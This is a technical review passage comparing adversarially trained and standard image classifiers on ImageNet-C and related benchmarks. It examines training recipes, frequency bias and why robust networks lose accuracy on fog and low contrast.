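| ImageNet-Real | 88.2 | 83.8 | 80.9 | 80.5 |
| ObjectNet | 26.3 | 16.5 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 36.6 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 8.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 51.3 | 56.8 | 32.8 | 50.7 |
| ImageNet-V | 19.9 | 11.5 | 13.3 | 9.4 |
| ImageNet-C | 53.2 | 38.8 | 34.3 | 36.6 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 21.5 | 23.6 | 10.9 | 22.2 |
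| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.2 | 43.6 | 23.7 | 35.7 |
| Average | 49.3 | 42.9 | 35.8 | 39.1 |

Both robust networks do better on art, altered textures and sketches. These images lack the fine texture of photographs, so Liu and colleagues infer that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape. Their analysis of image frequencies also suggests this. But robust networks do worse on unusual viewpoints and on the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against earlier hopes that features learned by adversarial training would carry over to natural changes in general.

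The gains on style also look smaller next to those from pretraining. A ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K beats the robust version on all three datasets, scoring 62.0 on ImageNet-R, 25.1 on Stylized-ImageNet and 48.8 on ImageNet-Sketch.

### A training recipe for robust XCiT networks

The robust XCiT networks in the table come from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022). Transformers usually need heavy data augmentation in standard training because they have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks. The usual recipe combines MixUp, which blends two images and their labels; CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another; RandAugment, which applies random transformations; and Random Erasing, which blanks out a region.

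This recipe worked poorly with adversarial training. The small transformer XCiT-S12 reached 28.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 35.5% for an earlier robust ResNet-50, although XCiT is more accurate under standard training. Debenedetti and colleagues then trained 32 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet to find which settings were responsible. They tried all sixteen combinations of the four augmentations on a network with 3 million weights. Removing all four raised robust accuracy from 35.4% to 39.2% and clean accuracy from 56.6% to 66.8%.

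The final recipe makes three changes:

1. Increase the perturbation budget linearly from zero over the first ten passes through the data, so that early training is easier.
2. Keep only basic augmentation, which consists of random crops, flips and small colour changes.
3. Raise weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0.05 to 0.5.

On full ImageNet, adding these changes one at a time raised XCiT-S12's robust accuracy from 28.7% to 29.4%, then 38.8%, then 41.8%, while clean accuracy stayed close to 72%. Lighter augmentation gave the largest gain. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples already make training hard enough to prevent overfitting, so further distortion uses up the network's capacity without helping it generalise.

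The recipe also scaled to larger networks. XCiT-M12 reached 45.2% robust accuracy. XCiT-L12 reached 47.6% when trained with a two-step attack, but only 43.8% with a one-step attack, less than the medium network. The researchers also trained standard versions of the small, medium and large networks. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 8.0, 7.7 and 8.9 points respectively, so scaling up did not reduce the loss.

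Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that augmentation helped. Adding RandAugment to the adversarial training of Swin-S raised its robust accuracy from 48.7% to 49.7%, and adding Mixup as well raised it to 54.9%. They trained for up to 300 passes through the data, about three times as long as Debenedetti and colleagues did. Longer training gives a network more chance to overfit, which may be why augmentation helped. The two groups also used different architectures, so the cause is uncertain.

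### How closely the pairs match

The robust XCiTs have 26, 46 and 104 million weights, while Liu and colleagues list XCiT sizes of 45, 80 and 180 million. Their standard XCiTs therefore seem to be larger variants, so these pairs don't seem to be strictly the same architecture. Size probably explains little of the gap, because standard XCiT scores barely change with size, and the robust XCiT-M12 scores 19.9 points lower than the standard XCiT-S, which has about as many weights. Training differences may explain more of it, since the robust XCiTs were trained with only light augmentation, and augmentation often improves corruption accuracy.

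Wide-ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 with wider layers, scores 40.4 on ImageNet-C in its standard version and 18.5 in its robust version. This gap of 21.9 points is far larger than the gaps of 6 to 9 for ordinary ResNets because the standard baseline is unusually strong. The robust version scores between the robust ResNet-50 (15.3) and the robust ResNet-101 (20.6). The standard version's clean accuracy is 81.5%, 5.6 points above ResNet-50 and 3.3 above the much deeper ResNet-152.

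Width alone is unlikely to explain this. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), standard versions of the same two architectures scored 80.5% and 79.0% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a difference of only 1.5 points. The standard Wide-ResNet probably came from a newer training recipe. The standard ResNet-50 has about the same clean accuracy as a widely used older release, which Debenedetti and colleagues describe as trained without heavy augmentation. The robust ResNets were trained with heavy augmentation, according to the settings Liu and colleagues published. If the standard ResNet-50 is that older release, its gap of 8.0 points understates the harm from adversarial training.

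The standard and robust versions of ConvNeXt and Swin are better matched, because their standard recipes already include most of the augmentation and regularisation that Liu and colleagues used in adversarial training. The robust Swin and ConvNeXt networks score almost the same on ImageNet-C, at 37.1 and 36.5 for the S versions and 39.3 and 38.8 for the B versions. Swin has a smaller gap between standard and robust scores because its standard networks score lower, so this is not evidence that transformers tolerate adversarial training better.

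One remedy is to train every network with the same settings, as *RobustART* (2021) did in an earlier ImageNet benchmark. Liu and colleagues objected that this produces weaker networks than the best available. A shared recipe can also favour one side of the comparison. For XCiT-S12, Debenedetti and colleagues measured clean accuracy with both recipes:

| Recipe | Standard training (%) | Adversarial training (%) | Loss of clean accuracy |
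|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy augmentation, low weight decay | 80.5 | 71.7 | 8.9 |
| Light augmentation, high weight decay | 79.0 | 72.3 | 6.6 |
| The better recipe for each | 80.5 | 72.3 | 8.2 |

The light recipe gives the smallest loss partly because it weakens the standard network. Someone choosing between finished networks learns more from a comparison that uses the better recipe for each kind of training, while a shared recipe isolates the effect of the adversarial examples. A convincing study would report both comparisons and measure accuracy on corrupted as well as clean images.

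### Why ViT-B improved

ViT-B is the only network in the table whose ImageNet-C score rises with adversarial training, from 34.3 to 36.6. Liu and colleagues conjecture that adversarial examples act as data augmentation for ViT, whose weak built-in assumptions about images make it overfit easily. If they are right, the improvement should depend on how poorly regularised the standard network was, and better ways of training the same architecture should do at least as well.

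The other ViT-B networks in the benchmark fit this prediction. One was pretrained as a masked autoencoder, a self-supervised method in which the network learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. It scores 49.4 on ImageNet-C, 15.1 points above the standard ViT-B and 12.8 above the robust one. Another, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, scores 57.5. Adversarial training therefore achieves only a small part of the improvement on corrupted images that the architecture allows. Compared with either pretrained network, the robust ViT-B has a large corruption gap, like the other networks.

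The standard ViT-B also looks weak on clean images, with 75.8% accuracy compared with 82.4% for the smaller standard XCiT-S. Debenedetti and colleagues used heavy augmentation to reach 74.6% with DeiT-S, a similar transformer with about a quarter as many weights. The robust ViT-B was trained with RandAugment, Mixup, Random Erasing and weight averaging. If the downloaded standard network had less of this, ordinary augmentation could explain some or all of the 2.3-point gain. A standard ViT-B trained with the same augmentation would settle the question, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

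ViT-S complicates the explanation because it has the same weak assumptions about images, yet adversarial training lowers its ImageNet-C score from 32.0 to 27.8. Perhaps the larger network overfits more and so gains more from regularisation. The standard ViTs are consistent with this, since ViT-L has slightly lower clean accuracy than ViT-B. But two pairs of networks are too few to establish a trend.

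Adversarial examples can help ViT-B much more when the attack changes something other than individual pixel values. For *EasyRobust*, a software toolkit with published benchmarks, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a ViT-B with discrete adversarial training, which attacks a representation of the image as discrete tokens. It reached an mCE of 45.6, or 54.4 as 1−mCE, with 81.4% clean accuracy. This supports the idea that adversarial examples can work as augmentation, but it does not show that the conflict is gone, because *EasyRobust* gives no AutoAttack result for that network. Their ViT-B from ordinary adversarial training reached 43.0% under AutoAttack but has no reported ImageNet-C result.

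### Clean accuracy and the choice of budget

Some of the corruption gap may reflect the loss of clean accuracy. A rough check is to compare networks with equal clean accuracy. The robust ConvNeXt-L and the standard ResNet-152 both score about 78% on clean images, but the robust network scores 40.7 on ImageNet-C and the standard one 30.7. The robust Swin-S and the standard ViT-B both score 75.8% on clean images, and the robust network again scores higher on ImageNet-C, 37.1 to 34.3.

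These pairs differ in architecture, so they cannot show that adversarial training helps with corruptions once clean accuracy is equal. They do show that corruptions do not hurt robust networks unusually much, given their clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues also found that the accuracy of robust networks levels off as corruptions become more severe, while that of other networks keeps falling. Part of the robust networks' deficit on corrupted images is therefore already present on clean images, but users still get a less accurate network when images are corrupted.

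The drop in clean accuracy does not fully explain the corruption gap. From ConvNeXt-S to ConvNeXt-L, the clean drop shrinks from 7.1 points to 6.2, while the corruption gap stays at 14 to 15 points. A smaller drop on clean images is therefore weak evidence that the conflict between adversarial and corruption robustness is also shrinking.

All the robust networks in the main table were trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255, so the results cannot show how the gap changes with the budget. The benchmark also includes one ResNet-152 from another group that was trained against larger perturbations. It scores 17.5 on ImageNet-C, against 24.4 for the ResNet-152 trained at 4/255. This agrees with Kireev and colleagues' finding that large budgets reduce average corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the two ResNets also differ in other ways, including an added denoising step.

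Clean accuracy depends on the budget. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* reports results for the same architectures trained at budgets from 0.25 to 3 on the 100-class subset (values of this size imply the ℓ2 norm). ResNet-50 has 79.0% clean accuracy with standard training, 79.3% at a budget of 0.25, 74.3% at 1 and 69.9% at 3. Training at the smallest budget raises accuracy under an attack of size 0.25 from 45.9% to 73.6%. Small budgets can therefore give some protection with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Finding out whether the same holds for corruptions on large ConvNeXt or Swin networks would require testing a similar series of networks on ImageNet-C.

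### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In line with the 2023 results, *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that adversarial training raised error by 23% on ImageNet-C and by 54% on clean images, relative to a standard network. The standard network did better on most types and severities of corruption. The 23% increase lies between the increases in mCE calculated the same way from Liu and colleagues' results, which are 10% for ResNet-50 and 33% for ConvNeXt-L.

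The 2025 study also tested a modified method, Adv+. It cut error under attack by 65%, compared with 25% for the ordinary method, and raised corruption error by only 14%. So part of the loss on corruptions depends on how the adversarial training is done, and a better method can reduce it without giving up robustness to attack. The standard network still had the lowest corruption error of the three.

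*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reused four of the robust architectures, including ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L, and independently confirmed their published accuracies on the 1,000-image sample. This makes the robust-accuracy figures more trustworthy, but the paper did not check the ImageNet-C scores.

*VanillaBench* (2026) measures how much clean accuracy robust networks lose, using entries from the RobustBench leaderboard, including 30 ImageNet networks trained for the 4/255 setting. Across all its datasets, it matches 184 of 186 robust networks to a standard baseline, but only 90 are matched to the same architecture. The other 94 are matched to a similar one. Because so few exact pairs are available even for clean accuracy, researchers will probably need to train both networks in each pair themselves to reliably estimate how the corruption gap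 changes with scale.

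## Fog and contrast errors in large adversarially trained models

Liu and colleagues' benchmark gives the ImageNet-C gaps between standard and robust networks as averages over 15 corruptions. These averages do not show whether large robust networks are still weak on fog and low contrast, as robust networks were on CIFAR-10. Answering that requires separate scores for each corruption. Yin and colleagues offer the best-developed explanation of the weakness, which they traced to the spatial frequencies that a network uses.

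### Making a Fourier heat map

Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns. Each wave has a direction, a frequency (the number of stripes that fit across the image) and an amplitude (the strength of the stripes). Low-frequency waves make up broad gradations of light and dark, and high-frequency waves make up fine texture and sharp edges. The Fourier transform calculates the amplitude of every wave in an image.

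A Fourier heat map shows how often a network fails when one wave is too strong. Yin and colleagues made their maps as follows:

1. Pick one frequency, with coordinates (i, j), and build the pattern $U_{i,j}$ that contains only that wave, scaled to an ℓ2 norm of 1.
2. Multiply the pattern by a fixed size v and a random sign r, and add it to each test image X, separately for each colour channel.
3. Measure the network's error rate on the altered images and colour the point (i, j) accordingly.
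4. Repeat for the other frequencies, with the lowest at the centre of the map.

The altered image is

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

The CIFAR-10 experiment used 1,000 test images to compare a standard network, an adversarially trained one and one trained on images with added Gaussian noise. The perturbations had an ℓ2 norm of v = 4, eight times the usual attack budget of 0.5. The standard network failed often at every frequency except the very lowest. The other two did much better at high frequencies, but their error maps had a smaller region of low error at the centre, where the lowest frequencies are plotted.

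A second test gave the same result. Yin and colleagues added random noise with an ℓ2 norm of 8, restricted to a band of frequencies. When the band covered only the lowest frequencies, the standard network's error rate was less than half that of either of the other two networks. When it covered high frequencies, the standard network had the highest error rate.

Their ImageNet heat maps did not include an adversarially trained network, so all their evidence about adversarial training comes from 32×32-pixel images.

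### Why fog and low contrast change the low frequencies

To find the frequencies that a corruption affects, Yin and colleagues subtracted the clean image from the corrupted one and took the Fourier transform of the difference. Gaussian noise has about the same strength at all frequencies. Most kinds of blur remove fine detail, so the difference lies largely in the high frequencies. For fog and contrast, the difference lies mostly in the low frequencies.

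The result for contrast follows from simple algebra. Lowering the contrast moves every pixel toward the image's mean brightness m. If c is the fraction of contrast that remains, the new image is m + c(X − m), and the change is

$$C(X) - X = -(1-c)(X - m)$$

Reducing an image's contrast changes it by a scaled copy of the image with its mean removed. Natural images have most of their strength in low frequencies, so the change does too. Fog adds a pale haze that varies gradually across the image, which is also a low-frequency pattern.

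### Why small perturbations push a network toward low frequencies

The same property of natural images may also explain why adversarial training favours low frequencies. Suppose an image has a broad gradation with an amplitude of 40 on a 0–255 scale and a fine texture with an amplitude of 2. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 4 can add a wave of amplitude 4 at either frequency. This is enough to reverse the fine texture, turning 2 into −2, but it only reduces the broad gradation from 40 to 36. A network that must resist this attacker therefore does best to use the gradation and ignore the texture.

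Yin and colleagues' analysis of attacks is consistent with this. Perturbations that fooled the standard network had relatively more high-frequency content than natural images do. Those that fooled the adversarially trained network had mostly low-frequency content, much like natural images. This suggests that adversarial training left attackers mainly low frequencies to exploit.

The two-feature example in the theory of the trade-off depends on the assumption that fog damages the features robust networks use. The frequency account gives some evidence for this, most directly from a network that Yin and colleagues trained without adversarial examples but with a filter that removed high frequencies from its input. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 77% to 83%, and its accuracy on glass blur rose from 57% to 88%. But accuracy fell from 90% to 82% on fog and from 82% to 69% on contrast.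 Forcing a network to use low frequencies was enough to produce the same mixture of gains and losses as adversarial training.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve frequency, is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences in pixel values, and a low-contrast image contains only small differences. If contrast falls to a tenth, the broad gradation in the example shrinks from 40 to 4, which is the size of change the network has learned to ignore. This would explain why Kireev and colleagues found lower accuracy on fog and contrast with every increase in the perturbation budget. The filter experiment shows that frequency matters, but it doesn't rule out that this second effect also contributes.

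### The size of the loss on CIFAR-10

Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 73% on fog and 77% on contrast, almost the same as Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The two standard networks also scored about the same on fog, but Yin and colleagues' scored 90% on fog and 82% on contrast, and the contrast score is ten points lower than Ford and colleagues'. The loss on contrast is therefore 5 points in Yin and colleagues' paper and 15 in Ford and colleagues', and the whole difference comes from the standard networks. The loss on fog is more reliable because it is 17 or 18 points in both papers.

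Ford and colleagues also gave accuracies, in per cent, for each severity:

| Severity | Fog, standard | Fog, adversarial | Loss (points) | Contrast, standard | Contrast, adversarial | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9 | 86.8 | 8 | 94.7 | 86.7 | 8 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 84.7 | 10 | 94.2 | 84.6 | 10 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 79.2 | 15 | 93.7 | 82.1 | 12 |
| 4 | 91.7 | 68.4 | 23 | 92.5 | 76.4 | 16 |
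| 5 | 76.6 | 44.2 | 32 | 85.7 | 55.3 | 30 |

On clean images, the adversarially trained network trails by about 9 points. The gaps on fog and contrast are about the same at the lightest severity, so they need no separate explanation. The specific weakness on these corruptions appears as severity increases, and at the highest severity the gap is more than three times as large as on clean images.

Whether adversarial training helps overall can depend on how the results are averaged. In both papers, it raises average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. But Yin and colleagues also calculated an mCE relative to the standard network instead of AlexNet. The standard network scores 100 by definition, and the adversarially trained one scored 108, which is worse. Fog is a large part of the reason. The standard network makes few errors on fog, so an increase in the fog error rate from 10% to 27% counts as 2.7 times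 as many errors in the mCE. In average accuracy, the same change counts as a loss of 17 points, which gains on noise and blur can easily offset.

### Evidence that complicates the frequency account

Low-frequency damage does not seem to be the whole problem. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves in the heat map, but its accuracy on actual fog fell at every severity, including from 74% to 46% at the highest.

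They suggested that the two ends of the frequency spectrum are not symmetrical. A network loses little by learning to ignore high frequencies, because natural images have little energy there. Low frequencies contain much of the information about the object, so a network that learns to ignore variation in them loses some of what it needs. The results on the heat map and on fog also moved in opposite directions, so a heat map cannot replace a test on fog.

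Training on random noise can also cause this weakness. In Ford and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, training on mild Gaussian noise lowered accuracy to 71.5% on fog and 58.9% on contrast, and the contrast figure is 18 points below the adversarially trained network's. Any training that makes a network insensitive to small, fine-grained changes may have the same effect.

AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that its designers tuned for clean accuracy, did not reduce accuracy on fog or contrast. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations to keep the test fair. The resulting network scored 95% on both fog and contrast, and 78% on shot noise, up from 68% for the standard network. A network can therefore improve on noise and fog together, but this result does not show whether it can do so while also resisting adversarial attacks.

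On ImageNet, the test files themselves can hide the loss. Ford and colleagues had no suitable adversarially trained ImageNet network in 2019, so they tested an Inception v3, a convolutional network, trained on Gaussian noise. They applied the corruptions themselves and also used the more heavily compressed public files. Averaging their accuracies over the five severities gives:

| Test images | Fog, standard (%) | Fog, noise-trained (%) | Contrast, standard (%) | Contrast, noise-trained (%) |
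|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruptions applied directly | 59.9 | 54.0 | 45.2 | 39.0 |
| Public files | 52.4 | 52.3 | 35.9 | 35.8 |

A loss of about 6 points on each of fog and contrast almost disappears in the public files, because their extra JPEG compression hurts the standard network more and cancels its advantage. Adversarially trained networks also tolerate JPEG compression well, so their fog and contrast losses may look too small on these files.

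### Frequency bias in larger networks

Liu and colleagues carried the frequency analysis over to large ImageNet networks, though with a different measurement. They passed each image through a filter that keeps only low frequencies and widened the filter step by step. For each image, they recorded the narrowest filter that still let the network give the right answer. Their frequency bias is the average over the N′ images that the network classifies correctly:

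$$f_{\mathrm{bias}} = \frac{1}{N'}\sum_{i=1}^{N'} \min f_c(x_i)$$

Here $f_c(x_i)$ is a filter width at which the network classifies image $x_i$ correctly. A lower value means that the network can manage with lower frequencies alone. These are the values for the smallest and largest networks of each family that they measured:

| Network | Standard | Adversarially trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
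| ResNet-50 | 32.1 | 22.8 | 9.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 28.3 | 23.3 | 5.0 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 29.9 | 23.9 | 6.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.7 | 21.9 | 4.8 |
| ViT-S | 29.1 | 22.5 | 6.6 |
| ViT-B | 28.5 | 21.3 | 7.2 |
| XCiT-S | 28.3 | 23.8 | 4.5 |
| XCiT-L | 28.6 | 25.7 | 2.9 |
| Swin-S | 30.5 | 21.6 | 8.9 |
| Swin-L | 24.9 | 20.8 | 4.1 |

Adversarial training lowers the value in every pair, for both convolutional networks and transformers. The value for Swin-L with standard training may come from a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, because the benchmark's accuracy results include no Swin-L with standard training on ImageNet alone.

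The difference between standard and robust networks shrinks with size in every family except ViT, but this is weak evidence that scale solves the problem. In the ResNet, ConvNeXt and Swin families, it shrinks because larger standard networks also need fewer frequencies. The robust ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L have lower values than their smaller robust counterparts, so they need even less fine detail. The robust value rises clearly with size only in XCiT.

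Frequency bias measures which frequencies a network relies on, not how accurate it is on fog. The filter removes high frequencies and leaves the low ones intact, whereas fog damages the low ones. A network that needs only low frequencies on a clean image might still use finer detail in a foggy one. Consistent with this, the standard Swin-L and the robust ResNet-101 both have a frequency bias of 24.9, but the pretrained Swin-L scores 61.3 on ImageNet-C and the robust ResNet-101 scores 20.6.

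The comparison may also somewhat exaggerate the effect of adversarial training. Each network's average covers only the images it classifies correctly, and robust networks classify fewer correctly. If the additional images they get wrong are the ones that need fine detail, their average would fall even if adversarial training did not change how they treat the remaining images. Measuring both networks on the images that both classify correctly would remove this problem.

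In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that the frequencies to which a network is sensitive depend on its architecture and dataset as well as its training method. They measured sensitivity from the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. They also built a training penalty that changes these sensitivities, and it improved accuracy on robustness tests.

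*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) provides more recent evidence, from newer networks, that reliance on low frequencies causes errors on fog. The networks had learned to use low frequencies as a shortcut on tasks that depend on texture. Fog cut accuracy on these tasks by as much as 70%, and removing the low-frequency components improved it by up to 40%. Gaussian blur, which damages high frequencies, had little effect on the networks that relied on the shortcut. The study did not involve adversarial training.

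### Training a vision transformer on one family of corruptions

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (June 2026), Gao, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether robustness to one family of corruptions carries over to another. They fine-tuned six versions of a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K, three on Gaussian blur and three on Gaussian noise, each at a different severity. They trained each version on 10,000 corrupted ImageNet images and tested it on 1,000 new ones. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, but it is closer to ordinary data augmentation because no attacker chose the changes.

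Fine-tuning on blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to between 72.5% and 75.3%, with the largest gain from training on the most severe blur. Fine-tuning on noise similarly raised accuracy on noisy images. Neither noticeably changed accuracy on the other corruption or noticeably reduced it on clean images.

Gao and colleagues then looked for changes inside the networks. They applied the final classifier to the output of earlier layers and found that the fine-tuned networks reached the correct class at an earlier layer. They also used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into separate features, and found that the features of clean images and their blurred copies were about as similar after fine-tuning as before. This suggests that the fine-tuned networks made better use of features they already had, which would fit the lack of transfer.

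The study bears only indirectly on fog because it tested neither fog nor contrast. It is also small, with one architecture and 1,000 test images. At that sample size, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the study could miss small effects. Gao and colleagues treat blur as a low-frequency corruption, whereas Yin and colleagues found that it mostly changes high frequencies. If the latter is right, both families damage high frequencies, and the frequency account predicts some transfer between them. In Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, training on noise raised accuracy on glass blur from 57% to 80%. The ViT may have shown no transfer because of the short fine-tuning, the pretraining or the architecture, and the experiment cannot separate these.

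### Scores for each corruption on adversarially trained transformers

*Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022) gives the clearest results for an adversarially trained transformer. The paper mainly compares networks with recordings from the visual cortex of primates, but its appendix lists ImageNet-C errors for each corruption. The transformer, CrossViT-18, processes the image in patches of two sizes and is much smaller than ConvNeXt-L or Swin-L.

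The researchers started from pretrained weights and fine-tuned for five passes through ImageNet with one-step attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. They also rotated the training images by multiples of 90 degrees. The baseline is the same model fine-tuned with the rotations but no attacks. Each figure below is a percentage of AlexNet's error on that corruption, so lower is better.

| Corruption | Rotations only | Rotations and adversarial training | Change |
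|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 64.3 | 107.9 | +43.6 |
| Contrast | 67.6 | 100.4 | +32.8 |
| Defocus blur | 75.7 | 90.2 | +14.5 |
| Brightness | 54.7 | 65.0 | +10.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 75.4 | 80.7 | +5.3 |
| Glass blur | 85.3 | 78.7 | −6.6 |
| JPEG compression | 76.4 | 58.7 | −17.7 |
| Pixelation | 75.4 | 57.4 | −18.0 |
| Mean of all 15 | 73.1 | 79.5 | +6.4 |

The mean error rises by 6.4 points, and fog and contrast account for about 80% of the increase. Over the other 13 corruptions, the error rises by 1.5 points on average. On both fog and contrast, the robust transformer makes more errors than AlexNet, a network from 2012.

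The penalty therefore extends beyond convolutional networks and tiny images, and pretraining did not prevent it here. It also appeared at half the standard ImageNet budget. The frequency account fits most of the large changes, including the gains on JPEG compression and pixelation. It fits the increased errors on noise and defocus blur less well, because a network that relies on low frequencies should do better on those corruptions.

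This network kept 54% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 2/255, while the baseline fell to zero. A third version, with adversarial training but no rotations, is poor evidence about robust networks because it learned to resist only the kind of attack it was trained on. It scored 60% against a one-step attack of the same size but 2% against the 20-step attack.

The baseline is weaker than the original pretrained CrossViT-18, which has an error of 37.2 on fog and 37.0 on contrast. Fine-tuning with rotations accounts for part of the decline in performance from that model, so only the comparison in the table isolates the effect of the attacks. That comparison includes only one network of each kind.

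Training a ViT against a different kind of attack gives the opposite result on fog. *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (2022) introduced discrete adversarial training, the token-based method that *EasyRobust* later used on ViT-B. It raised a ViT's accuracy on all 15 corruptions, including fog (from 61.6% to 69.6%) and contrast (from 60.2% to 71.7%). It also raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy from 39.2% to 41.1%, but lowered its accuracy on fog and contrast.

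Adversarial training therefore does not have to harm a transformer's accuracy on fog. The harm seems to depend on what the attacker is allowed to change, and the difference between the ViT and the ResNet-50 suggests that architecture or pretraining matters too. The conflict may remain, because these results do not establish that the ViT resists pixel attacks at the usual budget. Pyramid adversarial training changes the attack in another way, by letting the attacker make broad changes as well as fine ones.

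### The missing results for the largest robust networks

A search found no ImageNet-C scores for individual corruptions for the robust ConvNeXt-L or Swin-L, or for any other network of that size trained against pixel attacks. Released evaluation files may contain such scores, but Liu and colleagues' main results give only averages and curves of accuracy against severity. It is therefore unknown whether the fog and contrast penalty persists in the largest networks.

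The gap matters because these networks are still widely used. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* identified three other models that started from these networks' weights among the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet entries on RobustBench in February 2025.

The robust ConvNeXt-L's published mCE is 14.7 points worse than its standard counterpart's, or about 220 points summed over the 15 corruptions. Fog and contrast together contributed about 76 points in CrossViT-18. The robust ConvNeXt-L therefore probably does worse on many other corruptions too, unless its losses on these two are far larger than CrossViT-18's.

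Even with a small average gap, a model could do much worse on fog. The robust ViT-B scored 2.3 points higher on ImageNet-C than its standard counterpart. If it had CrossViT-18's losses on fog and contrast, it would need to improve by an average of about 8.5 points on the other 13 corruptions to produce the same result. This is possible, since CrossViT-18 improved by about 18 points on two of them.

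Testing each pair on fog and contrast at all five severities would supply the missing scores without any new training. Liu and colleagues have released their robust networks, and the ImageNet-C code is public. The corruptions should be applied directly to the validation images, because compression in the public files could hide the loss that the test is meant to measure.

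## Adversarial training that starts from pretrained weights

CrossViT-18 became much worse on fog and low contrast even though its adversarial training started from pretrained weights. But this is one fairly small network, and "pretraining" covers several procedures. Some networks get standard pretraining and no adversarial training. Others get standard pretraining followed by adversarial fine-tuning, which is adversarial training that starts from the pretrained weights. A third group starts from image-text models such as CLIP, which learn from photographs paired with captions. Each procedure needs separate evidence on whether one network can keep the corruption accuracy that pretraining provides and also resist attacks.

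### Standard pretraining alone

Pretraining without attacks can greatly raise corruption accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, ViT-L scores 35.4 on ImageNet-C after standard training on ImageNet alone and 65.3 with ImageNet-21K pretraining. The effect on adversarial robustness is much less consistent. Under AutoAttack, ImageNet-21K pretraining made ViT more robust and Swin less robust. Masked-autoencoder pretraining made ViT less robust, especially at large perturbation budgets. All of these networks were less robust than adversarially trained ones.

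The largest recent study of training data in this area is by Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 networks, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, on six categories of altered image:

- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- two families of geometric patterns laid over the image
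- objects cut out and pasted onto artificial backgrounds
- ImageNet-C
- ImageNet-R, the collection of art and cartoons

Their measure is the attack success rate, or ASR: of the images that a network classifies correctly at first, the percentage that it gets wrong after the change. Averaged over the six categories, the fitted trend for a training set of N images is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} N$$

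Ten times as many images therefore go with an ASR about 3 points lower. But networks trained on more data also tend to be larger (the correlation is 0.59), so this trend mixes two effects. A joint fit that includes the number of parameters P gives

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} N - 12.53\,\log_{10} P$$

In the joint fit, ten times as many images lower the ASR by only half a point, while ten times as many parameters lower it by 12.5 points.

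The joint fit probably understates the value of data, judging by the study's comparisons within one architecture. Zimmerli and colleagues tested two CLIP networks of the same size from the MetaCLIP project, one trained on 400 million images and the other on 2.5 billion. The joint fit predicts a difference of 0.4 points between them, but the average ASR fell from 27.1% to 24.3%. On ImageNet-C, the ASR averaged over the five severities fell from 28.9% to 24.9%. The choice of images mattered more than the number. Two other CLIP networks of this size, each trained on 2 billion images from other collections, had ASRs of 22.0% and 15.4% on ImageNet-C.

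Extra data also helped less on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-R. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that large web collections contain many paintings and cartoons but few images with the noise, blur and weather effects found in ImageNet-C. This fits the earlier suspicion that adding clear photographs to the training data may not prepare a network for fog.

Despite its title, the study mainly measures robustness to corruptions and changes of style. It provides little evidence about adversarial robustness in the sense of worst-case perturbations, because none of the six categories uses the network's gradients to search for a damaging change, and most of the changes are the same for every network. Zimmerli and colleagues name gradient-based attacks as the next thing to test.

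### The same network from random and pretrained weights

Liu and colleagues tested whether pretrained weights are a better starting point than random weights for adversarial training on ImageNet. They trained Swin-B from random weights, ImageNet-21K weights and weights from SimMIM, a self-supervised method similar to the masked autoencoder. They also trained ViT-B from random weights and from the weights of CLIP's image encoder. The accuracies below are in per cent, with attacks at 4/255.

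| Network | Starting weights | Clean | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Random | 76.6 | 60.2 | 57.3 |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-21K | 77.5 | 59.2 | 57.4 |
| Swin-B | SimMIM | 77.2 | 59.1 | 55.9 |
| ViT-B | Random | 74.7 | 52.2 | 49.7 |
| ViT-B | CLIP image encoder | 69.0 | 46.3 | 42.8 |

The starting weights made almost no difference to the final result for Swin-B. The attacks used 1,000 images, so each robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and each row comes from a single training run. The 0.1-point advantage of ImageNet-21K is too small to be meaningful, and it reverses under PGD. The 1.4-point deficit of SimMIM could also be chance. The 6.9-point drop for CLIP is too large to dismiss as chance.

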